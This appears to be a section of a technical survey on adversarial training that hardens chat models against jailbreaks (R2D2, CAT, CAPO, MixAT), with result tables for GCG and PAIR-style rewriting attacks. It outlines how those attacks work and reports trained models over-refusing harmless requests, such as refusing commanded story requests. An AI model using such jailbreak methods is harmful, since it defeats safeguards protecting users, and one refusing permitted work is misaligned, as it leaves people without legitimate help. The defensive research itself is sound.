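A chat model has no single correct label for each input. Developers want it to refuse harmful requests, even when an attacker disguises them, and to answer everything else well. The usual loss has three terms, each with its own weight:

a_u · L_utility + a_t · L_toward + a_a · L_away

L_utility replaces L_clean and is the ordinary loss on a good answer to a normal request. L_toward is the loss on a refusal when the model receives a harmful request with the attack applied. L_away is the logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer to that attacked request, so lowering it makes the harmful answer less likely.

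The utility term has to do more than the clean term does for images. Adversarial images come with every label, so a classifier cannot fit them by always giving the same answer. But the target for every attacked request is a refusal, so a language model can satisfy both adversarial terms by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced this loss in 2024 with a method called R2D2, found that they needed the utility term to prevent this.

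Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set the weights to 1 for utility and 0.5 for each adversarial term, and used seven normal requests for every harmful one. The equivalent α depends on how the code averages the losses. If it averages each kind of data separately, as the formula in the paper does, the adversarial terms have half the total weight. If it averages over the whole batch, they have one-eighth of it.

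The away term needs a further control because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing the term by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost switch off each adversarial term once it falls below a set value.

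A different away term, −log(1 − p), approaches zero by itself as p, the probability of the harmful answer, falls. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes this as the term used in the first adversarial training algorithm for language models. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried it but could not find settings that made a model robust and kept it useful.

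They also propose a loss that needs no normal requests, called CAPO. Let h measure how much more strongly the new model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did, as a difference of log-probability ratios. The loss for each harmful request is

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e² (about 7.4) times its value in the original model. Raising h further increases the loss, which helps keep the model from drifting towards refusing everything. A smaller β puts the minimum at a larger h, and in their tests it made the model more robust but less useful.

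### Attacking embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues reduce the compute needed for dynamic training by using attacks that don't have to correspond to real words. Their attack adds a small perturbation to each token's embedding and improves it with ten gradient steps, as PGD does for images. One attack takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for a five-step GCG attack in R2D2. R2D2 saves compute by renewing its attacks only every few training steps, but the researchers' methods still used at least 299 times fewer passes over a whole training run.

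An attacker who can only type text cannot submit perturbed embeddings, so the method works only if robustness to them carries over to real prompts. In the table, it sometimes does. CAT is the version with a utility term. The attack columns give the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. The rewriting attack (PAIR) uses another language model to rephrase the request.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded |
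|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Original | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | CAT | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma, 2B | CAPO | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7B | Original | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral, 7B | CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Protection carried over to GCG in every case, but CAT did little or nothing against attacks that rewrite the request on two of the three models. A rewritten request may lie much further from the original in embedding space than the perturbation budget allows. When the researchers trained with CAPO's loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate hardly changed, so the gain comes from the perturbations. Each robustness test used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

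The column of harmless requests shows a loss of helpfulness that standard benchmarks can miss. The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test normally run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as part of a conversation. Zephyr, a comparable chat model without adversarial training, scored 60.3%. But with the template on, R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests.

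Xhonneux and colleagues trace this to the stored harmful requests, most of which are commands. The R2D2 model refused when they commanded it to tell a story, but agreed when they asked politely. It had learned to associate refusal with a style of request, which is another shortcut learned from a narrow dataset. Developers can test for this by writing harmless requests in the same style as the harmful training data.

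Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden layers. In tests reported in the paper on MixAT, a method described below, one version left Zephyr willing to answer harmless requests, but for 97.5% of harmful requests, at least one attack still succeeded. Another version lowered this figure to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, about the level of guessing.

### Stored rewrites with fresh perturbations

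*MixAT* (2025) combines a fixed set with dynamic training. It starts from stored rewrites of harmful requests, made with a list of persuasion strategies, and adds embedding perturbations computed against the current model. The rewrite moves the starting point to a region that small perturbations of the original request would not reach, and the perturbation covers the space around it. For each batch, the method perturbs rewritten requests with a chosen probability and plain ones otherwise. (The paper calls this probability α, but it is not the adversarial weight.)

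The paper compares MixAT with training on the stored rewrites alone and training on perturbations alone. It also tests DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed plain requests. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. XSTest consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, so a low score means many unneeded refusals. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded.

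| Training | XSTest requests answered | Attack of the stored kind | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Stored rewrites only | 94.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| DualAT | 47.2% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Training on stored rewrites stopped nearly all attacks of the kind used in training and caused few unneeded refusals, but it left the model vulnerable to other attacks, as with image classifiers. Training with perturbations alone protected the model better against GCG than against rewriting. Combining the two made the model far more robust than either did alone, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless XSTest requests.

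Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, showed a larger drop in requests answered. The original model answered 98.0% of the XSTest requests, the one trained on stored rewrites 84.4%, and the MixAT model 40.0%. Training on stored rewrites also lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which measures the quality of conversation, from 73.3 to 58.6. Training on perturbations alone lowered it to 65.7, and MixAT lowered it to 55.6.

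Adding GCG examples to MixAT reduced the last column from 15.0% to 7.5% for Zephyr, but it took eight times as much computation and lowered the XSTest score from 74.0% to 56.4%. The reported attack rates are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that there were again 40 test requests. If so, the reduction amounts to three requests, as does the gap between DualAT and MixAT. The gap between MixAT and the stored rewrites alone is 25 requests, which is too large to attribute to chance.

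Measurements of the same defence can also vary between papers. *MixAT* reports a 7.5% success rate for the PAIR rewriting attack against the published R2D2 model. Xhonneux and colleagues report 60% in their results table and 40% in their text. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers, although the MixAT developers tested their own method.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding attack unchanged but gives more weight to attacked requests on which the current model does badly, much as Howe and colleagues favour high-loss examples when they draw from their pool. As with ambiguous images, the hardest requests may not be clearly harmful, so evaluating such a method requires a test like XSTest as well as a count of successful attacks.
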